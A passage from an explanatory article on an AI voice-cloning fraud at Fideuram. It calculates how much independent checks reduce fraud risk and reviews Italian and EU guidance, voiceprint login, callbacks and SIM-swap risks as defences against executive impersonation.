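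P(fraud after three passes) = F ÷ (F + 1)

F is the chance that a fraudster passes all three checks, and the 1 is the chance that a genuine sender does. If the checks are independent, F is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If a single deception passes all three, F stays at 0.1, because the second and third checks add nothing. Real cases may fall in between. The middle row of the table assumes that a fraudster who has passed the first check has an even chance of passing each of the other two.

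| Relation between the checks | F | Chance of fraud after three passes | Expected loss on €95 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.1% | about €95,000 |
| Partly linked | 0.025 | 2.4% | about €2.3 million |
| One deception passes all three | 0.1 | 9.1% | about €8.6 million |

The expected loss is the chance of fraud multiplied by €95 million, assuming the company pays the full amount and recovers none of it. The victim's experience is the same in every row, with all three checks succeeding, but the expected loss in the last row is about 90 times as large as in the first.

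Adding one independent check to the last row reduces the expected loss more than adding ten linked ones. If the fraudster also has a 10% chance of getting past a callback unrelated to the original deception, F falls to 0.01 and the expected loss falls by about €7.7 million, to about €0.94 million.

Most payment requests are genuine, so the starting chance of fraud may be below 50%. Even at 1%, three fully linked checks would leave an expected loss of about €96,000, far more than the cost of a call. Assuming that genuine senders always pass also overstates the checks' reliability. If a genuine executive failed each check 5% of the time, about 14% of real requests would fail at least one of three independent checks. Reviewing those payments again would take time but wouldn't lose the money.

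The Fideuram case was close to the bottom row. The WhatsApp message, the call supposedly from the lawyer Nastasi and the emails supposedly from his firm all reportedly came from the fraudsters. The call was therefore no evidence that Messina had sent the message, though Reuters describes it as confirming the instruction and Molesini presumably heard it that way. The call did add one difficulty for the fraudsters, who had to sound like Nastasi, but by then Molesini had apparently accepted the message.

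The power of attorney and the headed paper made the story more detailed, and people tend to find detailed stories more believable. But both were weak evidence, because a gang that can forge one document can forge several. Molesini could easily have checked with two sources outside the fraudsters' control by calling Messina on his usual number and Nastasi through A&O Shearman's switchboard. The call to Nastasi would have been useful even if Molesini had felt awkward about questioning Messina, his superior.

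### Official advice

Most current Italian advice on cloned voices is for bank customers and small investors. A 2026 information sheet from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published in Italy by the market regulator Consob, tells readers to watch for speech that is robotic, too fluent or lacking in pauses. It also warns that AI voices can sound very natural. That warning seems more important than the clues, because people do poorly in detection tests. The sheet also advises readers to stop and think before acting, which they can do without spotting a fake.

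ABI, the Italian Banking Association, warns customers that scammers use AI to imitate a bank or even a relative and to make people act quickly. It advises customers who are asked to move money to another account to stop and check through the bank's official channels. *Vishing*, a leaflet on telephone fraud from the Italian bank Banco Desio, recommends a similar callback, in which customers take the caller's name and contact the organisation directly.

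The Italian state police go further and advise complete distrust of anyone who claims to be from a bank's customer service or the police and asks for a transfer (Polizia di Stato, 2024). Banks never ask customers to move money by phone or email, the police explain, so customers can recognise the fraud from the request alone, without having to judge the voice, the number or the story.

A company could adopt the same kind of rule by announcing that its executives never order payments by phone or messaging app. An employee who received such an order would know from the order itself that something was wrong. The rule would work only if executives never made an exception, because after one real order by WhatsApp, employees would know that such orders can be genuine.

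The FBI's May 2025 warning about impersonated officials is closer to the executive's situation. In it, the FBI advised recipients to find the person's number independently and call it, and to agree on a secret word with their families. The programme of an Italian banking event (ABIEventi, 2026) lists fake voices for CEO fraud among the ways AI has changed crime against banks.

Supervisors have so far approached the subject more broadly. On 17 July 2026 the Bank of Italy and the insurance supervisor IVASS asked banks, other financial firms and insurers to assess the impact of the most advanced AI, according to *Cybersecurity e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), Diritto Bancario's programme for a seminar on the requests. A bank could include executive impersonation in that assessment, but the request does not appear to have been aimed at it. The request came five months after the Fideuram fraud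 and two months before the fraud became public.

### Voice login at banks

Some banks compare a caller's speech with a stored voiceprint to help confirm who is calling. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks use voice and video to help identify customers for logins, call centres and new accounts, and that they are adding further verification because of deepfakes.

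Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025 that it was "crazy" for financial institutions still to accept a voiceprint as authentication, because AI had "fully defeated" it, as quoted in Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). His warning is fair for a voiceprint used alone, but relying on one is less of a problem where a bank also requires something that a recording can't supply.

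European rules generally require this for payments. Tecnelab's *Biometria vocale Spitch spiega come i dati personali sono tutelati dalla tecnologia*, which gives the views of a company that sells voice recognition, explains that under the EU's payment services directive a bank must combine the voice with other factors. The directive recognises three kinds of factor: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a voice). The factors must also be independent, so that breaking one does not weaken another. The message, call and emails at Fideuram were not independent in this way.

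In October 2026, less than a month after the Fideuram story broke, Italian banks described their defences against cloned voices to the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The resulting article, *Voice cloning e banche* (2026), presents these as measures to contain and neutralise the risk of improper access, so they concern people who try to get into an account by sounding like its owner.

Molesini recognised the voice of a lawyer he knew on his own phone, then gave an order that he was entitled, or seemed entitled, to give. Nobody at Fideuram used a voice to log in, and his recognition of the lawyer involved no stored voiceprint or second factor. A bank would therefore not protect its chairman from this kind of fraud by improving voice security for its customers or by abolishing voice login.

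### Secrecy, rank and hijacked phone lines

Real acquisitions are also secret and urgent, so a company can't refuse every request that has those features. But an employee can call the executive back without breaching secrecy, because the executive already knows about the deal if it is real. A ten-minute call doesn't threaten the deadline either, since the buyer already has to wait longer than that for lawyers to draft the documents.

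The chief executive may be on a plane, or in a negotiation with the phone off, so the company can name a deputy beforehand whom staff may ask about any confidential deal. If neither can be reached, the payment should wait. Waiting will occasionally delay a real deal and may even lead to a penalty, but for a payment the size of Fideuram's, the penalty would have to be enormous to justify a 9% risk of fraud.

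Senior people also override rules, and this objection is harder to answer. A finance clerk who refuses the chairman risks more than the Ferrari executive, who knew Vigna well enough to discuss books with him. The chief executive can help by telling staff they must call back, and by thanking those who do so even when the request is genuine. A payment system that requires a second person's key to release money is more reliable, because the clerk can truthfully say they can't make the payment alone. Someone at the top can still order an exception, so the board would need to hear about every one.

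None of that would have been enough for Molesini, who was himself the senior person. He didn't need courage or permission to call Messina, but he did need to be in the habit of it, and a rule that applies only to subordinates would not have given him that habit.

Finally, a fraudster can intercept the callback with a SIM swap, by persuading a phone company to move the executive's number to a new SIM card. CERTFin (2021), the Italian financial sector's cybersecurity team, reported that SIM swaps always follow a theft of login details and had fallen considerably. It credited the fall to joint work by banks and phone companies since late 2019. That finding is five years old and concerns ordinary bank fraud, and a gang hoping for €95 million could put far more effort into taking over one phone number.

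Stealing the money this way would still be difficult. The fraudsters would have to take over the right line at the right time, answer in a convincing voice, and finish before the owner noticed that the phone had lost its signal. A company can make this harder by reaching the executive through an assistant or the office switchboard, or by requiring approval with a passkey in addition to the call. Taking over the phone number wouldn't give the fraudsters the passkey's secret key, so they would need a second, different attack.
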